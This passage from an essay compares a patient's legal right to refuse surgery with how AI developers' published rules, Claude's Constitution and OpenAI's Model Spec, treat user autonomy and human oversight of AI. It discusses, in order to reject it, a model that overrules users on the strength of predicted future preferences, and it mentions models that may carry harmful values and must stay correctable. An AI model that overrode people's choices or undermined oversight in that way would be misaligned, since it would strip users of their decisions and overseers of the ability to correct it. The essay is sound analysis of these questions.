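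A defender of the machine could answer that it might build a record on that kind of question too, by predicting which choices people later regret. If the record were good enough, Ruth might come to believe that she ought to have the operation. Refusing would then be unreasonable by her own standards. But the law protects unreasonable refusals, and Groll's distinction explains how a demand can bind other people even when they know it is a mistake. Lange's argument is about what Ruth should believe. If it also applies to action, it implies that she should seldom use her veto against such a system, but not that the surgeon may operate without asking.

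### What developers tell their models

AI companies have begun to publish rules for cases like this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It says Claude should respect a user's right to decide about "things within their own life and purview", which seems to include Ruth's operation but not the town's mosquitoes. For example, if a user wants a software bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug the user's way. A good surgeon defers in the same way when she argues for an operation and then cancels it because the patient refuses. Claude should also care about the user's long-term wellbeing, "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

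Like the justices in *Montgomery*, Askell and colleagues appeal to both people's right to decide and their competence to do so. They want Claude to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". If an AI system became much better than Ruth at determining what is good for her, her competence would be a weaker reason to let her decide, but her right to decide would not have to weaken as well.

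They also want Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI, "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". Similarly, Naomi's surgeon must put the needle down even if he is right. But Askell and colleagues want this because training is imperfect, so a model may have harmful values or mistaken views that people need to be able to find and correct. They tie this priority to the current period of AI development. Their reason would be much weaker once people could reliably verify a model's values, whereas Ruth's right to refuse surgery never depended on doubts about the surgeon's values.

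OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. One of its five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In the passage closest to Ruth's case, OpenAI writes that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). The model may consider how a user would respond to new information or more time to think, and may raise this with the user, for example if they are about to send an angry email. But a prediction of what the user will eventually choose does not count as the user's choice.

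This clearly rules out using a preference predictor to overrule someone who can speak, however accurate it is. If a model forecast on Monday that Ruth would agree to surgery by Friday, the surgery would still have to wait until she did.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gave a more general reason earlier in the year. Benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". If OpenAI trained its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everyone. This is a better reason than a claim about users' competence, because it would still apply to a model that knew far more than its users. It is also close to Mill's point about motive, since it concerns who controls the adviser.

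Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. His complaint is fair for the angry email, because waiting an hour to send it does almost no harm. Ruth's decision is harder because her artery could burst while she thinks.

Constantin reports that OpenAI also admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and either company can rewrite its rules. Askell and colleagues expect their document to change in important ways, and think parts of it may later look "deeply wrong". Ruth has much firmer protection against her surgeon, because if he operates after she has refused, he commits battery, whatever the hospital's policy.
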